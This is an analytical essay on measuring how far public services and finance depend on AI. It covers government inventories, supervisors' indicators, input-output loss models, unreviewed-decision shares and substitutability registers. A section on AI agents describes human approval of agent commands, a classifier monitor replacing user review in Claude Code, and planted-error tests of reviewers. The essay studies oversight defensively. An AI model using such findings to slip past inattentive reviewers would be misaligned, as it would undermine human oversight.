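US law requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

Even the growth rate is unclear. Government Executive compares the new total with 1,757 uses in 2024, a 105% rise. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133 uses across 41 agencies for 2024, a 69% rise. On ExecutiveGov's figures, the average per reporting agency rose only 24%, from 52 to 64, although the newly reporting agencies may be small and pull the average down. ExecutiveGov attributes the growth to both wider reporting and wider use.

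The total includes some uses that no service could depend on. FedScoop reports that it covers pilot projects and systems that agencies have not yet deployed, and that about 9% of the entries are retired. Retired systems are useful to know about because they may show that an agency went back to an earlier way of working, but the total includes them alongside systems in daily operation.

The omissions are more serious. The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and other agencies publish only the uses they consider fit for release. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the inventory, also decided that it was impracticable for agencies to report every use of AI in commercial off-the-shelf products individually. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies only to certify each year that they have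 such uses, unless a use is "high-impact". This is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but it leaves the AI that is easiest to overlook out of the inventory.

Agencies must report high-impact uses individually, but these reports don't show which services would fail without AI. OMB applies the label to AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an outside rebuild of the data, counts 445 such uses, about 12% of the inventory. It excludes another 110 that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then judged not to be. The label concerns the harm a system can do while it is running. It could therefore apply to a model that helps decide benefit claims even if staff could process every claim without it, and leave out a model that routes an agency's internal computer traffic even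 if nothing worked once it stopped.

Even a perfect federal inventory would capture only a small part of the problem, because OMB's inventory does not cover private companies. According to OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*, they make up 80% of the owners and operators of US critical infrastructure.

### Indicators for banks and insurers

Financial supervisors are better placed because they can require private firms to give them information. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected data on AI adoption. Only a few tried to assess how critical the AI was, and they usually relied on firms' own judgments. The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth.

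The Board's October 2025 report proposes indicators to improve on this. It uses "critical service" to mean an AI service that a financial firm buys and whose failure could threaten the firm's survival, critical operations or legal obligations. The table calls this a "critical AI service" to distinguish it from services the public receives, such as payments.

| What the Financial Stability Board wants to measure | Main indicators |
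|---|---|
| Adoption, directly | Inventories of AI uses by financial activity, type of AI and materiality; share of firms using AI, by use, model and firm size; firms' accounts of how they deploy it |
| Adoption, by proxy | AI patent applications; AI-related jobs; spending on technology and research |
| Critical AI services | Registers of critical AI services and their providers; number of critical applications from third parties; AI listed in plans for rescuing or winding up a failing firm; AI on banks' maps of what their critical operations need |
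| Shared providers | Number of AI services, and of critical ones, that rely on one provider or a closely connected group; providers' market shares; reliance on AI from particular countries |
| Reach across the system | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use third-party AI; share of the sector's assets that such firms own |

The proxies are easy to collect but weak. The Board's own figures show that AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks levelled off over the last three years, while US lenders' reported use of AI rose sharply in 2025. These figures cover different groups of firms, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone relying on patents alone would have missed the increase.

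The registers and provider counts are much more useful, because supervisors can combine them. Suppose twenty banks each report that they could cope for a week without their main AI supplier, and fifteen of them name the same one. A supervisor can see that all fifteen would need their fallbacks in the same week if it failed, which no individual bank would know. The indicators for systemic reach add some sense of scale, but they still record only whether a firm uses AI in critical operations. A bank whose payments would drop by 2% without AI counts the same as one whose payments would stop. Supervisors could fix this by adding a column to the register for how much capacity each firm would keep under one or two standard scenarios in which AI is withdrawn.

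The Financial Stability Board considers surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority among the richest public sources on third-party AI. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms said they used AI. The Board reports that third parties supplied 33% of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and that firms rated only about 16% of these as highly material. These figures imply that about 5% of all AI uses were both third-party and highly material.

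That 5% fits the Board's finding that financial firms had so far made limited use of generative AI in critical operations. But it is a share of uses, so a fraud model that scores every payment counts the same as a tool that summarises meetings. The firms also assigned the ratings themselves. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the survey covered 118 firms and that nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, partly because so much of it came from outside. Firms that don't fully understand a system are poorly placed to judge how much they need it.

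Reliance on the same few model providers grew faster. The top three accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of those named and the top three data providers for 33%, according to *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

These shares are based on how often firms name a provider, not how much work the provider does, and they can understate concentration. If ten insurers each name a different software vendor, the top three vendors have a 30% share, but seven of the ten may use the same company's language model. Firms ranked dependence on critical third parties as the second most important AI-related risk to the financial system, behind cybersecurity.

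The UK figures are now two years old, and the models that firms can buy have changed rapidly since then. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a reply to a parliamentary committee, the Bank of England promised a fourth survey in 2026. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes the survey as under way and still uses the 2024 figure of 75%. When the results arrive, the main figure to watch will be the share of third-party uses that firms call highly material.

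### How a loss spreads between sectors

When AI fails, a service that doesn't use it can still lose output if it relies on something that does. The inoperability input-output model is a standard engineering tool for estimating these knock-on losses. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (Haimes and Jiang, 2001) introduced it, adapting the economist Wassily Leontief's method for tracing how a change in one industry affects others. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I* (Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues, 2005) sets out the theory in more detail, and a companion paper applies it to attacks on electric power and telecommunications.

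The model is

q = Aq + c

Here q lists each sector's inoperability, the share of its normal output that it loses. *Inoperability input‐output modeling of disruptions to interdependent economic systems* (Santos, 2006) defines this as the percentage of production affected, relative to the desired level. The list c gives each sector's direct losses. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix A is the fraction of sector j's loss that sector i takes on. If the direct losses come from a withdrawal of AI, a sector's q is its dependence under that scenario, and 1 − q is its retained capacity.

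Take an invented economy with three sectors. A withdrawal of AI costs the software sector 0.4 of its output directly and does nothing directly to payments or hospitals. Payments take on 0.5 of software's loss. Hospitals take on 0.3 of software's loss, because they need records and booking systems, and 0.2 of payments' loss, because they have to pay suppliers and staff. Then

software: q = 0.4

payments: q = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

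hospitals: q = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16

The hospitals lose 16% of their output even though they use no AI, so an inventory of their AI systems or a survey of their AI adoption would miss this dependence. A quarter of the loss, 4% of output, reaches them through payments, so even a hospital that had mapped its own software suppliers would underestimate its exposure.

With more sectors, working through the chain by hand becomes impractical, so analysts solve for all the losses at once with q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) notes that the model settles at this solution if A is stable, meaning each round of knock-on losses is smaller than the one before.

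AI and infrastructure depend on each other, so a loss in one can spread to the other and back. Suppose data centres take on 0.8 of any loss in the power grid, the grid takes on 0.1 of any loss in data centres, and data centres lose 0.4 directly. The loop raises the data centres' loss only slightly, to 0.43, and the grid loses 0.04. If grid operators came to rely on AI so heavily that the 0.1 became 0.5, data centres would lose 0.67 and the grid 0.33. A fivefold increase in one link would raise the grid's loss nearly eightfold, because each sector's loss would add to the other's.

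### Where the links come from

The arithmetic is simple, so the accuracy of the results depends on the accuracy of the links. Economists usually calculate the links from national input-output tables, the records of trade between industries described earlier. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, argue that the model is a straightforward but potentially very relevant application of standard input-output analysis. The model therefore lacks data on AI services because the tables do.

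A less obvious problem is that the usual calculation estimates losses among suppliers, but an AI outage hurts the customers of software companies more than their suppliers. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, a 2025 paper on power outages, follows the standard procedure of treating the outage as a fall in final demand and estimating the losses upstream. Each link in such a calculation is the share of a sector's output that it sells to the sector in trouble. Software companies buy very little hospital care, so the link from software to hospitals would be close to zero, and the model would estimate almost no loss for hospitals. The links in the invented example have to measure what hospitals need from software, which the sales figures do not measure.

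Setola, De Porcellinis and Sforna (2009), in *Critical infrastructure dependency assessment using the input–output inoperability model*, argue that money captures only one dimension of dependence. An alternative is to ask people who run the services. Setola (2008), in *A Methodology to Estimate Input-output Inoperability Model Parameters*, used interviews with experts to estimate dependency links for Italian infrastructure, allowing for how long a failure lasts and how confident and reliable each expert was. Interviews suit AI better than sales figures do, but an expert who has never seen a hospital run for a month without its booking software can only guess at the effects. For electricity, researchers at least have large failures to study. Jonkeren, Ward and colleagues (2012), in *Economic impact assessment of Critical Infrastructure failure in the EU*, applied a version of the inoperability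 model to the 2003 Italian blackout.

The model's most serious weakness is that it keeps the links fixed, whatever the size or length of the loss. Real organisations cope with small disruptions and break down in large ones. Suppose hospitals can ignore a payments loss below 0.25 by paying their bills late, but take on 0.6 of the whole loss once it exceeds that level. In the original example, payments lose 0.2, so hospitals would lose 0.12 instead of the model's 0.16. If software lost 0.8 instead of 0.4, payments would lose 0.4. The fixed-link model would then put the hospitals' loss at 0.32, but they would actually lose 0.48, with 0.24 coming through payments and 0.24 through other links. The model overstates the small disruption and badly understates the large one, which regulators most need to plan for.

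Fixed links can also produce impossible answers. If payments took on 0.5 of software's loss, and hospitals took on 0.8 of software's loss and 0.6 of payments' loss, then hospitals would lose 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, or 110% of their output, when software failed completely.

Researchers have developed versions that relax the assumption. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) lets the links change with the state of each infrastructure and applies the method to connected power and water networks. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes computable general equilibrium models, which can represent substitution and other non-linear responses. Both need more data than the basic model, and for AI even the basic links are mostly unknown.

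The strength of these links will also change over the years. A hospital that takes on 0.3 of software's loss today may take on 0.6 once the last staff who remember paper records have retired. A supplier list would not show this change, because the hospital would not have bought any new AI.

The basic model can still help show which unknown link matters most. In the original example, suppose experts put the strength of the hospitals' link to software anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Hospitals would then lose between 8% and 24% of their output. If their minimum service level is 80% of normal, they could end up above or below it depending on the strength of that link, so it is the first estimate to check against real outages and switch-off tests.

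## Counting decisions made without human review

A map of a service can list all its AI components without showing whether anyone checks their decisions. An unreviewed decision is one that takes effect without a person having examined it. The share of such decisions seems a natural measure of how far people have handed a service over to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar measure for large companies. These decisions are hard to count because the total depends on what counts as one decision, and because many reviews consist only of someone clicking a button.

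### What to count

A decision here is an output that will change what happens to a person, payment, machine or record unless somebody stops it. A fraud model makes one decision for each card payment it scores, whether it approves or declines the payment. Approvals have to count because thieves profit from the payments a model wrongly approves.

What counts as one decision is less obvious for an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps. Suppose an agent fixes a fault in a bank's software by running 60 commands, and a programmer reviews the finished change before it goes live. Counting commands gives 60 unreviewed decisions, while counting finished changes gives one reviewed decision. Counting finished changes is better if the commands only affected a copy of the software on the agent's own machine. But if one command deleted customer records, that command also counts as a decision.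 A workable rule is to count an action separately whenever rejecting the finished change would not undo its effects.

Review needs an equally strict definition. A reviewer must look at the particular case, with enough information and time to form a view and the authority to change the outcome. Someone who sets the score above which a model declines payments makes one decision that affects millions of others, but does not review any of them.

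| Arrangement | What the person does | Example | Does the decision count as reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Agrees before the decision takes effect | A manager signs off each loan | Yes, if the manager examines it |
| Supervision with power to intervene | Watches, and can stop or reverse a decision | An operator watches a model schedule pumps | Only if the operator examined it before it took effect |
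| Later sampling | Checks some decisions afterwards | An auditor reads one paid claim in 200 | No |
| No review | Looks only if someone complains | A filter deletes junk mail | No |

Later sampling can still reveal that a model has gone wrong in time to repair some of the damage. But the auditor reads only one claim in 200, and the insurer has already paid it by then. Supervision is the easiest arrangement to miscount, because an operator responsible for 3,000 decisions an hour may be able to stop any of them but have time to examine only 20.

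### Banks and insurers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, asked firms about automation in 2024 and 2026. In 2024, according to the Bank, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning they could make a range of decisions alone but people were supposed to oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

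The survey that was still under way when the UK government wrote its adoption plan came out on 26 October 2026 as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). 196 firms responded, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of these 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy. 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the following year.

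Two per cent of 105 firms is two firms, which suggests UK finance has barely begun to hand decisions over. Many unreviewed decisions probably fall within the 46%, though, because an agent that acts within predefined rules does not normally wait for a person to approve each action. The match with the 2% from 2024 means little, since the older figure is a share of AI uses, not firms. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also warns that both the respondents and the questions changed between the surveys.

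Neither survey counted decisions, and the share of decisions that are fully automated can be very different from the share of uses. Suppose a bank has 50 AI uses. One of them approves or declines 2 million payments a day with no reviewer, and the other 49 each make 1,000 decisions a day that staff check. Full automation then covers 2% of the bank's AI uses but about 98% of its AI decisions.

The answers about later checks are less reassuring than those about autonomy. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half did ongoing monitoring and about half periodically reviewed their systems. Firms often rely on the supplier instead. The Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems. Third-party systems now make up 53% of all highly material systems, up from 35% in 2024.

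The survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) noted, so firms with poor controls may have been less inclined to fill it in. The Financial Stability Board found that most of the AI reporting that financial authorities organise is also voluntary, and that they typically collect it ad hoc.

### Online platforms

Platforms do report individual decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why, and all but the smallest platforms must send the same statement of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. The form has one field for whether software detected the content and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Dividing the number of fully automated statements by the total gives the share of decisions that were fully automated, which cannot be calculated from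 the UK surveys.

That share is hard to interpret because "partially automated" could describe a moderator's ten-minute review of a difficult post or a two-second acceptance of a model's suggestion. Platforms also fill in the form themselves and may define the categories differently.

The database also holds only decisions to restrict something. When a model scans a post and leaves it up, the platform files no statement, although leaving up a threat of violence can do more harm than deleting a joke. The duty to file also excludes deceptive commercial content posted in bulk (roughly, spam), which software probably handles with the least human help. The share of all platform decisions made without human review is therefore likely to be higher than the database suggests.

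Users can complain, and the Act does not let platforms settle complaints by automated means alone. Users who complain therefore get a later review, but complaints cannot replace a random sample.

### Agents that ask permission

AI agents now ask programmers to approve actions many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Users can have it ask permission before it acts, or let it work without asking.

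Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on Claude. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

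Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it only about ten times, according to a summary of the study on the website jc-aiwiki. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to supervising the agent and being able to intervene. An analyst would therefore conclude that they reviewed less if the measure were approvals, but more if it were interruptions.

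jc-aiwiki reports that 73% of actions by agents that other companies build have a human in the loop. "Human in the loop" can mean anything from approving each action to giving the agent its instructions, so the remaining 27% is better read as a minimum for the unreviewed share than as an estimate of it.

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic starts new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model checks commands in place of the user, as Hightower (2026) describes in a newsletter on AI engineering. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change partly by the finding that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

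### When a review is not a review

An approval rate of 97% is weak evidence by itself that reviewers aren't reading what they approve. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. To find out whether reviewers are reading, someone has to give them cases they should reject.

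Anthropic compared how often human testers and a classifier stopped dangerous commands. According to the software blog Hyrax, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic makes the classifier and used the comparison to defend a product decision, so the result needs independent replication. If the result holds, it also shows that counting decisions made without human review can mislead. The August change formally removed human review from a vast number of commands, but people had been stopping only about one dangerous command in seven. An AI checker does not count as human review, however good it is, so the share of commands without human review can rise while the work gets safer.

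Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. Some users may have rejected a plan only because they had a new idea. Still, the contrast suggests that people review a few substantial decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

Any organisation with human reviewers can run a similar test. Experts write cases in which the AI's recommendation is wrong, modelled on mistakes the system has made. Software mixes these cases into the normal queue and stops them from taking effect if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers know that tests happen but not which cases are tests. An analyst calculates the share they catch and breaks it down by type of error and how long the reviewer has been working. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by projecting images of fictional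 weapons onto their X-ray displays.

The planted errors have to be rare, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. If one case in ten contains a planted error, reviewers will catch a larger share than they would in ordinary work where one case in a thousand contains an error. But a precise estimate also requires many planted errors. Catching 15 out of 50 gives a catch rate of 30% with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 43%, whereas catching 300 out of 1,000 narrows the interval to between 27% and 33%. A small team may need months to review that many planted errors.

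Regulators have begun to ask for meaningful human oversight, but not yet for the rate at which reviewers catch errors. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice include keeping human oversight meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. The Legal 500 reports that the FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports should include some errors that reviewers caught, but not the number they missed, so a catch rate cannot be calculated from them.

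### From a catch rate to an unreviewed share

A hypothetical insurer's AI systems make 1,000,000 decisions a year, and 400,000 of these get no human review. Reviewers approve or reject the other 600,000, and in a test they catch 30% of errors inserted deliberately.

The nominal unreviewed share is 40%. If the catch rate equals the share of cases that reviewers truly examine, they examine 180,000 and leave 820,000 unreviewed, or 82%. In general,

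U = 1 − (1 − u)c

where u is the share of decisions with no reviewer, c is the catch rate, and U is the share that nobody truly examines.

The assumption about c is the weak point, because careful people miss errors too. Let e be the share of cases that reviewers examine, and d the chance that they spot an error in a case they examine. If they never catch an error without examining the case, then c = e × d, and e = c/d. A 30% catch rate can therefore result from very different amounts of review.

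| Chance of spotting an error when examining a case (d) | Share of the 600,000 examined (e) | Unreviewed share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 40% |

So 82% is close to the worst case, though the unreviewed share could be slightly higher if reviewers catch some errors by luck. If they reject 5% of cases without reading them, but spot every error in the cases they do read, e falls to 0.26 and the unreviewed share rises to 84%.

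The insurer can estimate d by giving its reviewers the same errors again, with unlimited time and a warning that the batch contains errors. It should use different reviewers for each half of the errors, so that nobody sees the same case twice. If they catch 75%, e is 0.40 and the unreviewed share is 76%.

Payroll records offer a separate check. If it takes at least three minutes to examine a case properly, and the insurer paid for 12,000 hours of reviewing, reviewers cannot have examined more than 240,000 cases. That is also 40% of the 600,000, so the two methods agree. If the paid hours had been enough for only 100,000 cases, the inserted errors would probably have been so obvious that reviewers spotted them at a glance, and the insurer should write subtler ones.

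Anthropic's test has the same ambiguity. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean the testers examined one command in seven, or that they read every command and failed to recognise most of the danger. The change over a session is easier to interpret. If the testers' ability to spot danger stayed constant, a drop from 17% to 5% means they were examining about 70% fewer commands by the end, whatever the value of d. Tiredness may also have dulled their judgment, in which case the number of commands they examined fell by less than 70%.

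### Weighting by stakes

Most of the insurer's million decisions hardly matter. Suppose 900,000 of them sort customers' messages and the other 100,000 settle claims. On the 82% reading, the million decisions might break down as follows.

| Decision | Number | Cost of a wrong decision | Share unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a message | 900,000 | £1 | 90% |
| Settling a small claim | 99,000 | £100 | 10% |
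| Settling a serious injury claim | 1,000 | £50,000 | 10% |

The weighted share weights each decision by the cost of getting it wrong, then divides the total for unreviewed decisions by the total for all decisions. That gives £6.8 million out of £60.8 million, or 11%.

If the reviewers of injury claims become overloaded and the unreviewed share of those claims rises from 10% to 60%, the plain count rises only from 82.00% to 82.05%, which nobody would notice. The weighted share rises from 11% to 52%.

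Choosing the weights takes judgment, because a wrong refusal can cost the insurer very little and ruin the person refused. Adding up costs one decision at a time also misses the extra harm done when a model repeats an error. A model that misroutes one message in a thousand is a nuisance, but if it misroutes every message that mentions a death in the family, the harm is much more than £1 a message. Analysts can publish the result under two or three sets of weights to show how much it depends on the choice.

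Some of the data needed for weighting already exist. In 2024, firms in the Bank of England survey rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. But the Bank reported these ratings separately from the figures on autonomy, so we cannot tell whether the fully autonomous 2% were trivial. Materiality also reflects a use's importance to the firm, including to its solvency, more than the harm to any one customer.

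The size of the firms matters too. In the 2026 survey, ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The 2% of firms with broadly autonomous agents could be two small lenders or two of those ten, with very different consequences.

Whether an agent's action can be undone is a reasonable stand-in for its stakes. The jc-aiwiki summary of Anthropic's study puts irreversible actions at 0.8% of the total. Although 73% of actions had a human in the loop, we can't tell from these two figures whether all, some or none of the irreversible ones did.

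### What the share says about dependence

A count of unreviewed decisions would make the insurer's message-sorting model and the bank's fraud model look much alike, but the insurer's model is far easier to do without. Nobody reviews 90% of its decisions, yet the insurer barely depends on it, because customers could pick a department from a menu instead. The bank's model has no reviewer either, but card payments would fall sharply without it.

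A service can also depend heavily on AI even when people review everything. At the water utility in the previous section, an engineer could bring the unreviewed share to zero by examining every pump schedule, and could catch most planted errors. But without the forecast behind the schedules, the utility would deliver only 70% of its normal output. The endoscopists who detected fewer growths after losing their AI may be a real example, since it had assisted them without deciding for them.

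Inserted-error tests come closer to measuring dependence if analysts measure d and e separately. A low e means reviewers are rushing, which a manager can fix within weeks by shortening the queue. A low d means they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one even with unlimited time. They have either lost the knowledge to make the decision or never had it, and that takes far longer to fix. A high d is weaker evidence that the utility could do without AI, because recognising a bad pump schedule is easier than drawing up a good one, and the utility would also need enough engineers to draw one up every day.

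## Measuring what could replace AI if it were withdrawn

Substitutability is how fully, how fast and at what cost something else could do what an AI system does. A water utility with enough engineers to schedule its pumps by hand can keep running without its forecasting model. Most organisations also have other options, such as renting a different company's model. Banks, supervisors and researchers already rate substitutability, but most of their ratings measure how easily one AI product could replace another, not whether anyone could do the work without AI.

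### Another supplier, a downloaded model, or no AI

Suppose a government benefits agency uses a language model to decide 200,000 claims a month, and then loses it.

The quickest remedy is usually another supplier's model, if the agency has prepared for the change. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), a proposal for armed forces that buy commercial models, describes how to prepare. The buyer's software converts every model's output into one common format before any other system uses it. The buyer also keeps its own rules on authorisation and escalation, so that they do not exist only in the supplier's prompts or filters. Without this work, the agency would have to rewrite its instructions for the new model and test it on old claims before using it on new ones.

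A second supplier protects the agency when one company goes bankrupt or has an outage, but it helps much less when several suppliers fail together, as three did in September 2026.

For that, the agency could keep a model of its own. Some developers publish the learned parameters of their models, and anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. No supplier can switch off a copy on the agency's own computers. An older version of a commercial model gives weaker protection because it usually runs on its supplier's computers, so the agency would lose it along with the supplier.

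Open models are now good enough to be a serious replacement. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2026 that they trail closed models by about four months. If that is right, an agency whose present system is a year old could probably find an open model at least as capable. But the general lag may not hold for a particular task, and the agency would still need suitable computers and people who can run them. It might also object to the available developers. The Financial Stability Board counted six open models among the top 25 on LMArena, a public ranking of language models, in July 2025. They came from Google and three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax.

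Switching to a rival's model or a downloaded one doesn't help if the reason for withdrawing AI applies to every model. Researchers might discover a flaw that all large language models share, or a court might forbid automated decisions on benefits. The agency would then have to work without AI, using caseworkers, ordinary software that follows written rules, or both.

A country can therefore do very well on the first two options even though it has lost the last. It might have five competing suppliers, free models nearly as good as the paid ones and a tested procedure for switching between them, while no caseworker has decided a claim without AI for five years. Easy switching may even speed up the loss, because a manager who can change suppliers in a day has little reason to keep paying caseworkers.

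*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* counts a system as replaceable if it can either switch to another model or run in a reduced fallback mode, so a system could qualify even if it has no fallback that works without AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of rules for halting AI systems, finds that none of the continuity rules requires the capacity to deliver the service without AI.

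### What EU financial firms record

The most detailed replaceability ratings in official use come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures in finance and has applied since January 2025. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, using the forms set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024). When a supplier's service supports a critical or important function, the firm must rate how replaceable the supplier is.

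| Column in the register | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Substitutability of the provider | Not substitutable; highly complex substitutability; medium complexity in terms of substitutability; easily substitutable |
| Reason, if the answer is "not substitutable" or "highly complex" | Lack of real alternatives; difficulty of moving the data and work elsewhere or back in-house; both |
| Existence of an exit plan | Yes; no |
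| Possibility of reintegrating the service | Easy; difficult; highly complex |
| Impact of discontinuing the service | Low; medium; high; assessment not performed |
| Alternative providers identified | Yes; no; assessment not performed |

The reasons matter because they have different remedies. If no other company sells the service, a bank can do little alone except build a substitute. If other companies sell it but switching is hard, the bank can redesign its systems to make switching easier.

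The reintegration column, which covers bringing work back inside the firm, is the important one for dependence on AI because it comes closest to recording whether the firm could manage without AI. But a bank can bring work in-house either by hiring analysts or by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines. It could answer "easy" in either case, although only a bank that hired analysts could cope with the loss of all language models.

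The exit-plan column has a similar weakness. Firms enter "yes" whether staff rehearsed the plan last month or nobody has looked at it since the last audit. Firms must enter the date they last audited the supplier, but this part of the register has no field for the date they last tested the exit plan.

Each firm writes its own definitions of the substitutability, reintegration and impact ratings and files them with the register. One insurer might use "easily substitutable" for a replacement that takes a weekend, and another for one that takes six months. Supervisors can read the definitions, but they cannot simply add up the ratings across firms.

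Elsewhere in the register, firms must state a recovery time objective for each function, in whole hours. A bank might report that payments must be running again within four hours, and that the supplier behind them is of "medium complexity" to replace. The supervisor can't tell from this whether the bank could replace the supplier within four hours. Requiring firms to report the replacement time in hours as well would solve this, and they would have to do some testing to answer honestly.

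### Which suppliers count as critical

EU supervisors use these registers to decide which technology suppliers matter so much to finance that they should supervise them directly. DORA sets four criteria:

- how badly financial services would suffer if the provider failed on a large scale, given the number of firms it serves and their assets
- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far firms rely on the provider for critical or important functions
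- how hard the provider would be to replace

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement by the EU's securities regulator, describes how the three EU-level financial regulators collected the registers, assessed the suppliers with national authorities, and gave those they judged critical a chance to respond. In November 2025 the regulators designated 19 companies as critical. According to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, these include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg.

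No company whose main business is developing AI models was on the list as of 2 December 2026. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, thought AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. He also said the companies were interested in joining the regime. The UK made its first four designations under a similar scheme in July 2026. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) names Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

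Neither scheme has designated OpenAI or Anthropic, but both have designated companies in groups that also develop AI models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, all develop such models. UK regulators can oversee only the systemic services these companies provide to the financial sector.

An AI developer's substitutability rating is a poor guide to dependence on AI. Suppose a bank relies on a language model for its customer service, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell one that could do the job. A supervisor who compares suppliers could reasonably rate each of them easy to replace, although the bank could not run its customer service if all three were withdrawn. The problem grows as suppliers compete more closely. A supervisor could still designate a developer that is rated easy to replace, because other criteria may outweigh substitutability.

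Designation also addresses a different problem from a fallback. According to the law firm Linklaters, designated suppliers undergo an annual assessment of how they manage risk and must set up an EU subsidiary if they lack one. Supervisors can inspect them and impose penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover. These measures should make outages less likely or shorter, but they do not reduce the bank's dependence. Google Cloud and Microsoft both still had outages that disrupted financial firms in the autumn of 2026, a year after the EU designated them.

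For now, supervisors can only act on AI developers through their customers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) reports that a joint statement by the EU authorities in July 2026 set out how financial firms should manage the risks of the most advanced models, but placed no new legal duties on the models' suppliers. Firms must already write protections into their contracts, including the rights to terminate and to get their data back. Those clauses help a bank that is moving to another supplier, but not one that has to do the work itself and has no staff who could use the data.

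### Why the supervisors' indicators miss non-AI replacements

The Financial Stability Board found little sign in its 2025 survey that supervisors were looking closely at how replaceable AI services are. That finding is now a little out of date, because the EU considered substitutability when it designated critical technology suppliers a month after the Board published the survey. But the EU assessed technology suppliers in general, and it designated no specialist AI developers.

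The Board proposes four indicators of substitutability:

- the relative cost and performance of widely used AI services
- the cost and time of switching between AI services
- the number of competitive providers of models, hardware, infrastructure and data
- the number of firms using "vertically integrated" AI systems, in which one company supplies several layers, such as the cloud and the model

The cost-and-performance indicator is the easiest to collect, because authorities can take it from public rankings of language models and suppliers' price lists without asking banks for data. But those rankings do not include caseworkers or ordinary software. Suppose a rival to the benefits agency's supplier halves its price and matches the supplier's quality. The indicator improves because the agency now has a better alternative, but the agency's ability to work without any language model has not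 changed.

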